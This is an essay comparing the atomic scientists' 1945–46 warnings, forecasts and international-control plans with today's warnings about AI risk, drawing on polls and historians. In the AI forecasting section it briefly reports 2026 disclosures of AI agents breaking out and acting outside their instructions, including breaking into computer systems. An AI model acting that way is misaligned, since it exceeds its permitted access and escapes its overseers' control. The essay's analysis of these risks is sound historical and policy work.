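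The argument that there was no defence persuaded fewer people. Only a quarter of the public accepted it in 1946, while well over a third believed that the United States would develop a defence before other countries could make the bomb. They reasoned that scientists who could invent the bomb could also invent a defence. The public's admiration for the scientists therefore made it harder for them to get their warning across.

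One poll came close to measuring the scientists' influence directly. In September 1945 the National Opinion Research Center asked two versions of a question about whether other countries would discover the secret of the atomic bomb. In one version, the interviewer first explained that most scientists expected this to happen within ten years. According to Graham, that raised the share who agreed by only about five percentage points. But about four in five people already believed it, so the scientists had few people left to convince.

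### Did the fear backfire?

Boyer argues that the campaign helped to produce the arms race the scientists were trying to prevent. They worsened the fear that followed Hiroshima, hoping that frightened people would demand international control. The negotiations failed, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and people who were still afraid looked for safety in having more and bigger weapons than anyone else. The public overwhelmingly supported Truman when he approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. Boyer's main witness is Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin* and a leader of the campaign. Rabinowitch wrote in January 1951 that the scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred" and left Americans "half-educated", aware of the bomb's power but not of diplomacy as the best escape from it.

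The polls support this argument less well than one might expect. It assumes that the public was frightened, but half the public was not worried at all in August 1946, after a year of alarming coverage in magazines and on the radio. It also assumes that the campaign hardened people's views. The scientists failed to change public opinion on keeping the secret, but 73 per cent already wanted to keep it in August 1945, before the campaign began, and the figure was almost the same in October 1946.

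Boyer's case is stronger on the making of bombs. Time reported a later Gallup poll in which only 55 per cent still thought that developing the bomb had been a good idea, down from 69 per cent in September 1945, while 70 per cent wanted the United States to go on making bombs, up from 61 per cent in May 1946. Boyer would predict both changes. But Americans were also losing faith in the Soviet Union. Graham finds that the share who expected the Russians to cooperate averaged in the high 40s for most of the war, in the mid-30s from October 1945 to the end of 1946, and in the low 20s after that. The news alone could have convinced someone who had never heard of Urey that the country needed more bombs.

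In October 1949, just after Truman announced the Soviet test, 68 per cent said they would accept international control if it meant an end to making bombs, nine points more than two years earlier, and support for destroying existing bombs rose from 40 to 57 per cent. Part of the rise may come from a change in the question, which now specified that all other countries would have to do the same. Still, if fear turned people against control, support should have fallen most after the Soviet test. Graham also finds that officials wrongly expected the test to cause public hysteria. He considers this mistake a major reason why they enlarged the stockpile and built the hydrogen bomb.

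Polls from the Korean War provide evidence for both sides. In 1951, 67 per cent of Americans told Gallup that the United States should drop an atomic bomb first in an all-out war with Russia. Gallup suggests that worries about safety may have contributed. Boyer reports that by late that year, slightly more than half supported atomic attacks on "military targets" in the Korean conflict. But in Gallup's tally of answers on what to do about Korea, only 9 per cent proposed using atomic weapons.

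Boyer's argument is stronger on the scientists' remedy, international control. They described the bomb vividly but explained international control very vaguely. People who feared the bomb but did not know about the American plan for control had little to ask for except more bombs. In July 1946, a few weeks after the United States had presented the plan to the United Nations, only 29 per cent of the public had heard of it.

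Alarm may also have restrained leaders. Graham argues that public opinion and pressure from the British government pushed a reluctant Truman administration into negotiating over atomic weapons. Most of the cabinet opposed international control, but support for talks was so strong that nobody openly argued against them. Secretary of State James Byrnes came round to the idea after seeing confidential polls, including one he ordered himself that took only 24 hours. This is good evidence that public opinion influenced the agenda, but weaker evidence that the scientists did, since Graham finds no sign that the general public took its views from better-informed people. He also finds that opponents of international control understood the polls better and used them to turn the debate towards the atomic secret.

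Horror of the bomb had some effect on Truman too. During the Berlin blockade of 1948, Secretary of the Army Kenneth Royall, who had helped draft the May–Johnson bill, urged a nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. Truman refused, telling him that the bomb was not a military weapon and was used to wipe out "women and children and unarmed people." Truman had probably learned this from Hiroshima rather than from the Federation.

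The most convincing example comes from Boyer's own book. After American tests in 1954, scientists warned that radioactive fallout was contaminating pastures and milk. Boyer thinks the resulting fear played a crucial role in bringing about the 1963 treaty, which confined American, Soviet and British tests to underground sites. This time frightened people could demand something specific, and governments could grant it without giving up any weapons.

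### Open letters on AI

AI researchers who warn of catastrophic risk also helped to build what they fear, but they have had no event like Hiroshima to show the danger. In 2023 they were asking people to believe in a danger nobody had seen, so it mattered greatly who was speaking. Leaving Google gave Hinton much the same standing as the physicists had in 1945, and leaving Anthropic did the same for Coxon in 2026.

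In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no major laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signers, announced his own AI company that July. The extinction statement of May 2023 proposed no remedy, so the heads of the leading companies could sign it alongside people who wanted to stop them.

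The institute's October 2025 statement did make a demand, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton and Bengio signed again, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Other signers included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and more than 100,000 people later added their names. Prince Harry brought fame, and Bannon's name next to those of prominent Democrats showed that the worry crossed party lines, but the statement still relied on Hinton and Bengio for its expertise and most of its moral authority.

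The public was uneasy about AI before most of these appeals. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll two weeks before the extinction statement, 61 per cent of Americans said that AI posed a risk to humanity. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50 per cent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute published with its 2025 statement, 64 per cent thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute was campaigning for that position, so its poll should be read with some caution. But Gallup, working with a think tank that promotes American competitiveness in technology, got a similar result in 2025, when 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development.

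None of this looks like the response Boyer describes, in which fear makes people want more of what frightens them. Americans in 1950 feared Soviet bombs, and American bombs seemed to offer protection. Most people who worry about AI worry about the systems American companies are building, and more of those systems would not reassure them. That could change if the public came to fear Chinese AI more than AI in general, and Mike Johnson's case against a moratorium already rests on rivalry with China.

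Fear of AI led some people to join the race to build it. In 2015 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They founded OpenAI with others later that year. They accepted the warnings about AI's danger but had not been offered a remedy they believed in.

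### The charge that the warnings are marketing

Nobody could suspect Urey of a commercial motive in 1946, but AI companies sell AI, and critics have argued since 2023 that talk of extinction is good for their business. Some say it makes the products sound more powerful than they are. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied to the letter of March 2023 that such talk inflated what the systems could do and distracted people from the harm that companies were already causing. Another version of the charge concerns regulation. In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI research group, said that large companies were stoking fears of extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available models. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made a similar accusation against the heads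 of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but he had an interest as well, because Meta was giving its models away.

Hinton answered Ng that his departure from Google did not fit the theory of a conspiracy by big technology companies. This reply works well for Hinton and for Bengio, who has spent his career in universities, but less well for the companies' leaders or for employees whose shares rise with the value of the firm. A sincere warning can also help to sell the product. The charge about regulation is weakened by the fact that the companies have often fought binding rules when legislators proposed them. In 2024, for instance, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm.

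In November 2026 the criticism came partly from people who take the danger seriously. The Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's Dario Amodei had signed the centre's earlier statement on extinction risk. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the complaint was that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, and the centre counted more than 1,000 names within a week.

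Some of the signers were safety researchers and others want AI to develop faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed about how dangerous it is. But they could agree that Anthropic's conduct did not match its warnings. The company has long argued that powerful AI is coming regardless of what Anthropic does, and that it is better to have cautious developers at the frontier than to leave the field to others. That may be true, but people can accept it only if they already trust Anthropic's judgement about itself. Hinton needs less trust because he gave up his job before asking people to listen to him.

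## How accurate the scientists' 1945 predictions were

A warning can also earn trust by coming true, but that helps only if it comes true while people can still act and if they credit the forecasters. The atomic scientists' forecasts from 1945 and 1946 were good on how soon another country would have the bomb and on the arms race that would follow, but much worse on what governments would do with their weapons.

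### The first Soviet test

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and 23 days after Hiroshima. The historian Gordin recounts in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that American estimates had ranged from two years to never, and that the news shocked almost everyone. Half of the estimates in the table come from him, Bush and Conant's from the Department of Energy's history of the Manhattan Project, and the CIA's from Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005). The intervals are counted from the date of each forecast, except that Franck and colleagues counted from the first demonstration of the bomb, which turned out to be Hiroshima. Where a forecaster gave a range, the error is measured from the nearer end.

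| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Claim | Expected date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 or 4 years | September 1947 to September 1948 | 11 months too early |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | 3 or 4 years after the first demonstration | August 1948 to August 1949 | 3 weeks too early |
| Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | October 1951 | 2 years too late |
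| Groves | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, working in secret | Late 1960 to late 1965 | 11 years too late |
| Bethe and Seitz | Early 1946 | 5 years | Early 1951 | About 18 months too late |
| CIA | October 1946 | Some time from 1950 to 1953 | 1950 to 1953 | 4 months too late |
| Compton | May 1948 | At least 4 years | 1952 or later | More than 2 years too late |
| CIA | 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | Mid-1953 | Nearly 4 years too late |

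Franck and colleagues came closest. Gordin, who leaves them out, concludes that even the physicists with short estimates expected the bomb too late. Szilard did, and so did Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, the two physicists who wrote on the question in *One World or None*. But Franck's Chicago committee and Bush and Conant expected it slightly too early.

The Chicago forecast was also vaguer than the table suggests. The committee estimated how long "other nations", not the Soviet Union in particular, might need to overcome the American head start. It added that these nations would need eight or ten years to draw even, which meant 1953 to 1955. The Soviet Union tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in November 1955, three years after the United States, but did not match the American number of warheads until the late 1970s. Whether the forecast came true therefore depends on what "even" means.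 Gordin calls this the problem of specification. Most forecasters did not say whether they meant the basic knowledge, a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. "Five years" was a popular answer in 1945, and people were still giving it in 1948.

Gordin also finds that people who knew more secrets tended to think the Soviets would take longer to build a bomb. Groves, who knew the most, fits the pattern, as do Compton and Oppenheimer. Compton said in 1948 that he would not be surprised if the Soviets had no bomb before 1970. Oppenheimer wrote that spring that they would not have one "for a long time to come", which he admitted in 1954 had been "a bad guess". But Bush and Conant, who had run wartime science and knew nearly everything, gave one of the shortest estimates, so the pattern is weaker than Gordin suggests.

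Groves had serious reasons for his estimate. He told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that other countries could catch up on the basic science in about two years, but that building the factories would be harder. The plutonium works at Hanford had needed more than 10,000 subcontractors, and American industry had taken over 18 months to learn some of the techniques. He thought another country might do it in five to seven years with a great deal of help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland. McMahon pressed him until he agreed that this was a guess, and pointed out that the project's scientists had a different one. Groves replied that those scientists had seen less of the industrial problems, and that the true figure might be 40 or 50 years. He also said he had no information that any other country was making a determined effort, although Stalin had by then given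 the bomb top priority.

The CIA's record shows that training in physics did not guarantee a good forecast. Its analysts were nuclear physicists and engineers, many from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. The range of dates they gave in October 1946 only just missed the Soviet test. As they studied the question further, they moved towards the later end of that range, and five days before the test they still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date.

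### Spies, German scientists and uranium

Most forecasters did not allow for Soviet espionage. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British delegation at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) cites estimates that espionage saved Soviet scientists about two years. If so, the Soviet Union would have tested its first bomb in about August 1951 without it. Szilard's estimate would then be wrong by two months and Bethe and Seitz's by perhaps half a year. The Franck committee's estimate would be two years too early, and Groves's would still be at least nine years too late.

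Officials needed to know when they would face a Soviet bomb, however the Soviets got it, so for their purposes the predictions should be judged against the actual date. The date adjusted for spying is a fairer test of how well the scientists understood the difficulty of the work. Bethe and Seitz had argued that no country would need to steal anything, and their prediction looks very accurate against the adjusted date. Groves knew more about the spying than almost anyone but, according to Gordin, seems to have left it out of his estimate.

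German expertise changes the scores less. Nikolaus Riehl, who had made uranium metal for the Third Reich, led a team producing it at Elektrostal, east of Moscow. The Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz and others worked on separating isotopes by the Black Sea. Steury thinks this helped the Soviets start quickly, but he overrates the Germans when he writes that Werner Heisenberg, their leading nuclear physicist, had been on the verge of building a bomb. According to von Hippel, American intelligence had concluded by 1944 that the Nazis never had a serious weapons project. German help doesn't excuse Groves's error either, because his estimate of September 1945 assumed that the Soviets would have access to German experts.

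A lack of good uranium ore, by contrast, slowed the Soviets down. A trust under Groves's control had secretly cornered 97 per cent of the world's known uranium supply. The best American ore was at least half uranium, whereas the Soviets often had to use ore with 1 or 2 per cent. With good ore, they might have had the bomb even sooner.

The mistake was to assume that the known uranium deposits were the only ones. Franck's committee had warned against this in June 1945, arguing that the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, very probably had large deposits. The CIA's analysts relied on prewar geological surveys even when other evidence contradicted them. Early in 1947 they learned that a chemical plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium of that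 purity was useful for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments could have supported the production of about 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts believed the Soviets did not have that much ore, so they concluded that the programme must be going badly. They gave January 1950 as the earliest possible date for a bomb.

Gordin thinks the physicists were partly lucky. The obstacles that Groves named were the ones that slowed the Soviets most, and the Soviets overcame them because Stalin could deprive the civilian economy of resources and strip factories from occupied Europe. This is a fair criticism of the physicists' reasoning, but it also applies to Groves, because his forecast needed to account for what Stalin would do.

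### The arms race

Franck and colleagues predicted that, without an international agreement, an arms race would begin in earnest no later than the morning after the first demonstration of the bomb. Von Hippel's account suggests it had already started, since Stalin launched a weapons programme in 1943 after learning of the American and British one. But Hiroshima made the programme urgent, and Stalin reportedly told its leaders, "The balance has been destroyed!"

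The number of warheads shows how far the race went. The figures for 1946 and 1950 come from a Department of Energy table, and the American peak comes from a later release (Department of Energy, 2024). The world totals are estimates by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues in *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025), which they have since updated.

| Date | Whose warheads | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | United States | 9 |
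| 1950 | United States | 299 |
| 1967 | United States, at its peak | 31,255 |
| 1986 | World, at its peak | About 70,300 |
| Start of 2026 | World | About 12,187 |

The Chicago scientists expected the United States to have "a really substantial stockpile" in five or six years, and it had 438 warheads in 1951. They greatly underestimated how powerful the weapons would become. They thought that in ten years a bomb might have the force of 20,000 tons of TNT, but the Nagasaki bomb roughly matched that two months after their prediction. The American test at Bikini in March 1954 was about 750 times as powerful as they had predicted.

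Most of the reduction since 1986 happened in the 1990s. About 9,745 of the remaining warheads were in military stockpiles and available for use in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026). The scientists were right to predict an arms race, and it was larger than they had imagined. This does not prove that their remedy would have worked, because Stalin might have built his bomb just as quickly after a demonstration on a desert island.

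### Spread, war, smuggled bombs and defence

The Carnegie Endowment's *Nuclear Time Capsule* (2005) calls the Franck Report a prescient warning about the spread of nuclear weapons. The report was right about the Soviet Union, but the movement's wider forecasts were less accurate. Bethe and Seitz considered Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland, and Time's *World War III Preview*, a review of the book, took them to mean that almost any industrial nation could start producing bombs in about five years. By 1951, only the United States and the Soviet Union had the bomb. France tested one in 1960 and China in 1964, but Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland never did. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

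The forecast was reasonable, if a bit hasty, about countries' ability to build a bomb, since several rich ones could have done so within a decade or so. But it was wrong about whether they would, because most of them decided they were better off without one.

The scientists' forecast of war was their least accurate. Franck and colleagues wrote of a path that "must lead to total mutual destruction" unless nations agreed on control, and *One World or None* put the same choice in its title. Two years after the war, Szilard wrote to the Attorney General that if the current trend continued for six months, events would more likely than not be beyond the control of the American and Soviet governments. Relations got worse, and the Berlin blockade followed in 1948, but both governments kept control. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

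The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is strong evidence against the view that war was nearly certain within a few decades, but weak evidence against the view that the risk was serious and would last. If the risk had been 5 per cent every year, the chance of getting through those 81 years without a nuclear war would have been less than 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been about 44 per cent.

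The scientists also misjudged why governments might refrain from using nuclear weapons. Ivan Oelrich, in *Revisiting One World or None* (2007), his introduction to a new edition of the book, finds that none of the contributors foresaw a Cold War between two great powers. They expected a large, changing group of nervous nuclear states, among which the threat of retaliation would be a much less reliable deterrent than it seems to have been. Oelrich was writing for the Federation of American Scientists, which had produced the book, so his criticism is more persuasive than his praise.

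Condon, the adviser to McMahon's committee, warned in the book that saboteurs could hide atomic bombs in American cities before a war, and that the country would have to become a police state to stop them. Franck's committee had the same fear. Condon gave no date, but so far nobody has set off a smuggled bomb, and the United States has not become the police state he described. Countries with missiles had little need to smuggle bombs. Oelrich thinks the warning became more relevant in an age of terrorism, and he may be right.

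The claim that there was no defence has held up better. Ridenour explained in the book why some bombs would always get through, and a few would be enough. No country can yet protect its cities against a large missile attack. The only other protection the scientists offered was to scatter the population. Szilard told senators that this would take the United States ten years at $20 billion a year, and the Soviet Union only two or three years, according to the press report *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. Both countries relied on retaliation instead, which people do not usually call a defence but which gave governments an alternative to international control.

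### Why accuracy brought so little influence

The first Soviet test came too late to help the scientists. When Congress and the administration were deciding policy in 1945, the Franck Report was secret, and an official who disliked Szilard's estimate of six years could choose Groves's estimate of twenty. Some estimates also suited the people who made them. Gordin notes that the air force, which would deliver the bombs, expected a Soviet weapon soon, while the navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected it later.

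Many senior officials accepted the short estimates anyway. According to the Department of Energy, the Interim Committee thought in the summer of 1945 that the United States was three to ten years ahead in production facilities, and conceded that the monopoly could not last. Most members still wanted to protect the secrets for the time being and keep American superiority. That September, Stimson told Truman that whether Russia needed four years or twenty to get the bomb mattered much less than whether it would then be a willing partner. Patterson wrote to Truman, in a memorandum that the State Department later published, that scientists feared atomic war could end civilisation. "If these men are right, and they may be," he added, the case for an agreement was stronger.

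The main disagreement was over how to respond to a short monopoly, not over when it would end. A short monopoly was a reason to negotiate quickly, while the United States still had something to offer, but also to build as many bombs as possible before the Soviets had any. Which of these an official preferred depended mostly on whether he trusted Stalin, and the physicists' correct predictions about uranium could not settle that question.

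The Soviet test confirmed the scientists' forecast, but it also hurt them. Von Hippel writes that Washington began hunting for whoever had given away the secret. The scientists repeated their 1945 argument that the most important part of the secret was already public, but officials did not believe them, and in 1950 Fuchs confessed to spying. Many people concluded that a scientist had failed to keep the secret, rather than that the scientists had correctly predicted how long it would last. The test also strengthened the case for the hydrogen bomb.

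People who made bad forecasts did not always lose influence either. The CIA abolished its estimates office in 1950, largely because it had failed to predict the Soviet test. But Oppenheimer's guess in 1948 was much worse than Szilard's in 1945, and he remained the government's leading adviser on nuclear weapons for several more years because officials consulted him for reasons other than his forecasts.

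Warnings are also harder to judge than most forecasts, because a warning that people heed may prevent the disaster and then look wrong. This may have happened with the spread of the bomb. Sweden worked towards a weapon and then gave it up, and later treaties gave other countries reasons not to start. But the same argument could excuse any failed prediction, so it needs evidence that somebody changed course because of the warning. There is some evidence of that for the spread of weapons, but much less for the prediction of war, since governments rejected the scientists' remedy and the war still did not come.

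### Forecasts about AI

Gordin compares the estimates of the 1940s with forecasts of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. The earlier question was easier because forecasters knew that the bomb worked and had one rival to watch. AI forecasters face company secrets instead of military ones, and they disagree about what they are predicting.

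Forecasts of specific abilities are easier to score, and researchers as a group have tended to expect those abilities later than they arrived. In 2016 a team led by Katja Grace surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers, who expected AI to write good high-school essays by about 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4 could do so in 2023. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave an average chance of 8.6 per cent that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Forecasters with strong records on other subjects gave it 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that standard in July 2025.

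Surveys about more distant abilities have moved in the same direction. In 2022, researchers saw an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. Researchers surveyed a year later put the date at 2047. That 13-year shift suggests that neither date deserves much confidence.

Some of the best-known people who warn about AI have erred the other way, by predicting progress too soon. In 2016 Hinton said it was completely obvious that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but hospitals still need them. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code in three to six months. That autumn he said this was true of many teams at Anthropic, but it was not yet true of programming in general. Like the predictions of "five years" in 1945, his did not specify exactly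 what would count as fulfilling it.

*AI 2027* is the most detailed of these forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published it in April 2025. In their scenario, AI matches the best human programmers in March 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. They considered 2027 a likely year for this, though some of them expected it to happen later. They predicted that by mid-2025 AI agents would solve 85 per cent of the problems in a standard test of software repair, but the best published scores that summer were about 75 per cent. When they graded their 2025 forecasts in early 2026, they estimated that measurable progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they expected, and judged most of their other predictions to be on course. That is a respectable result for such specific predictions, but they graded themselves, and their most important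 forecasts are not due until 2027.

The scenario could win attention without coming true. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look*, as did many AI researchers. In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five colleagues, including his co-author Thomas Larsen, proposed that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that would delay superintelligence until 2040. If governments did this, *AI 2027* would look badly wrong, and its authors would be delighted. Kokotajlo did not seem to expect an agreement. He told Axios it was still good to recommend the right policy to people who would probably not listen.

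All these are forecasts of what AI will be able to do. Forecasts of catastrophe need further assumptions, for example that people will lose control of very capable systems and that those systems will then do enormous harm. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 5 per cent. Progress in AI has weakened one common argument for dismissing the danger, that capable systems were a long way off, but it is much weaker evidence that such systems would kill anyone. Similarly, Bethe and Seitz were roughly right about how soon the Soviets could build a bomb, but the war implied by the book's title never came.

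The break-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 are better evidence, because researchers had long warned that AI agents might act outside their instructions. But breaking into computer systems falls far short of killing everyone. Waiting will not quickly show whose estimate of that risk is right, either. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at 1 per cent, while Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts it at more than 10 per cent. If humans survive the decade, the sceptic will have given that outcome a 99 per cent chance and Hubinger a little under 90 per cent, so the sceptic's forecast will have been only slightly better.

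## Technical authority and the failure of international control

Even if American officials knew when the Soviet Union would have a bomb, they still had to decide what to do about it. In the spring of 1946 the scientists had a chance to help with that too, by working out how the world could stop countries from building bombs in secret. This required technical authority, the power to say what is physically possible. A physicist can settle whether anyone can make a bomb without uranium, or how long a country would need to turn reactor fuel into a weapon. But technical authority does not include the power to decide policy. If a physicist tells a president that inspectors could never catch a certain kind of cheating, the president may conclude that the world needs a stronger system, or that no agreement is worth signing.

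People often trust scientists on matters well outside their expertise. Mian, Prager and von Hippel write in *Once More Into the Breach* (2021) that physicists have inherited a special credibility on nuclear issues, "perhaps more than we deserve". All three campaign against nuclear weapons and benefit from that credibility themselves. In 1946 Oppenheimer had more of this credibility than anyone, and the State Department asked him to help design a plan for international control.

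### Oppenheimer and the consultants

In December 1945 the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers proposed a UN commission on atomic energy, and the United States then needed a plan to put before it. On 7 January Byrnes appointed a committee to draft one under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its other members were Bush, Conant, Groves and John McCloy, a former assistant secretary of war. The committee soon handed the work to five consultants. Their chairman was Lilienthal, who then ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. Three of the others were executives from a telephone company, Monsanto and General Electric, and Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist.

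The five men visited Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, and from 25 February they met almost continuously. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, recalled that they had first expected to list some alternatives and recommend none. After a month they agreed on the essentials of a plan. Their report, dated 16 March, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. *The Manhattan Project* credits it mainly to Oppenheimer, and Y-12, the nuclear plant at Oak Ridge, credits him with the idea of controlling uranium from the mine onwards. Barnard, a telephone executive, was in no position to challenge him on nuclear physics. But the others probably influenced Oppenheimer too, since the international authority they proposed looks much like Lilienthal's Tennessee Valley Authority.

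Earlier American plans relied on inspectors to check what countries did in their own plants. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Bush and Conant suggested international inspection in 1944. Bush made it part of a staged plan in November 1945, and Byrnes took a version of that plan to Moscow the next month. The consultants also began with inspection but rejected it.

### Why inspection was not enough

Making fuel for power stations involves most of the same steps as making bombs. If a treaty banned only the bombs, a reactor would be legal or illegal depending on what its owners meant to do with the plutonium. Inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine to the weapon. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and accounts. Inspectors would also have to track where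 a country's scientists, and probably its students, worked.

The consultants doubted that good people would become inspectors. An inspector had to know as much as the people being inspected, and an engineer who knew that much would rather build reactors than audit them. They thought the work might attract the kind of man who had joined the Prohibition squads. They also expected foreigners prying into factories to be "as obnoxious to Americans as to any others". Any country that suspected its neighbours of cheating would have a reason to cheat as well.

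Barnard and colleagues had advice from a committee of Manhattan Project experts on what inspectors would need to see, but they wrote that their main reasons were political, social and organisational. Their best-known conclusion was mostly a judgement about bureaucracy and national pride, not physics. The three company executives and the head of a large public agency among them knew something about bureaucracy, but none of the four had tried to inspect a Soviet factory. The group may also have been too pessimistic about inspection. Later treaties have relied on inspecting national plants with some success, although many of the countries that agreed to this had little desire for a bomb.

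### What the authority would own

The consultants wanted the United Nations to create an Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium and run the mines. It would also run the plants that enriched uranium or made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could do other kinds of research freely and, under licence, run reactors that would be hard to use for weapons. The consultants expected atomic power to come about equally from the authority's own plants and licensed ones.

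This would make an inspector's job much easier. If the authority alone could mine uranium, any other mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, and inspectors would not have to prove where the ore was going. The same would apply to plutonium reactors. The authority would also do research and build plants, so it could hire good engineers and learn early about new ways to make bomb material.

The scheme depended on a fact that physicists could vouch for. Uranium is the only reasonably abundant natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and thorium is useful only to someone who already has uranium. The authority could hope to control two metals, but not clay, from which one high official had reportedly expected to extract atomic energy before long. This part of the report still holds, even though the consultants thought that nobody could reproduce the sun's fusion reactions on earth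 in the foreseeable future and the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, six years later. A hydrogen bomb needs a fission explosion to set it off, so control of uranium would have covered it too.

They were less reliable on geology. They believed that rich deposits occurred only in very special conditions, which would limit the areas the authority had to watch. The Soviet Union later used much poorer ore, so the authority might have had to watch far more places than they expected.

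Licensed reactors would run on "denatured" fuel, which was uranium or plutonium that the authority had mixed with another isotope of the same element to make it much less suitable for explosives. Isotopes of an element behave alike chemically, so a country could not separate them by ordinary chemistry. Some readers concluded that denaturing made atomic fuel harmless.

Groves then called together twelve Manhattan Project experts, including Oppenheimer, Bethe and Compton, to correct them. Their statement appears in a State Department press release of 9 April, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). They explained that a country would probably need one to three years to build a separation plant and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. If it had already built a plant in secret, it might need only months. Some denatured material would still explode, though far less powerfully.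 Zaidi and Dafoe go further, writing that denaturing is not technically possible. This is about right for plutonium but too strong for uranium, since most nuclear power stations now run on uranium too dilute for a bomb.

This was a good use of technical authority. Oppenheimer signed a correction that made his own plan look less safe than people had thought. Secrecy had partly caused the misunderstanding, because the consultants had not been free to publish the technical facts.

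A government could still send soldiers to seize the authority's plants. The consultants did not think a UN guard could stop an army, so they wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among several countries. A government could then seize only what was on its own territory, and its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. In a chapter reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they estimated that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough bombs to affect a war. Other countries would know at once and could use that year to defend themselves, if necessary by making their own bombs.

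So even if international control had worked as planned, the great powers would have been about a year away from atomic war. That was probably as much safety as physics allowed, but much less than people might have hoped for from a campaign that presented the choice as "one world or none."

The consultants left open how long the United States would go on making bombs. Acheson's committee wrote that the plan required production to stop at some stage, but not at the outset or at any specific time. Barnard and colleagues argued that the order of the steps might decide whether other countries accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it could work. They were right about the engineering, but the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, which cared most about when the United States would stop making bombs.

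### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American plan. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech to the UN commission on 14 June, kept the international authority and much of the consultants' reasoning but added punishments and removed the veto. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counterproposal that had almost nothing in common with either American version.

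| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous activities | International authority owns and runs them | International authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them but may not make bombs |
| Uranium mines | Authority runs them all | Authority controls supplies, with more room for private companies | Countries keep them |
| Violations | Other countries get a warning and respond | Agreed penalties for five kinds of offence | Each country punishes offenders under its own laws |
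| Security Council veto | Not discussed | No veto to protect violators | Veto applies |
| American bombs | Given up at a stage to be negotiated | Given up once controls are working | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch said that punishment lay "at the very heart of our present security system". Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto action against itself, and he wanted to remove that protection from a country that broke the atomic agreement. He argued that a government which seized a plant might have a bomb in 12 months, or much sooner with secret preparation, so there would be no time for a long debate. The consultants had used nearly the same estimate to reassure people that there would be time to respond to a seizure. Both arguments relied on the same physics, which could not establish whether a year was enough time.

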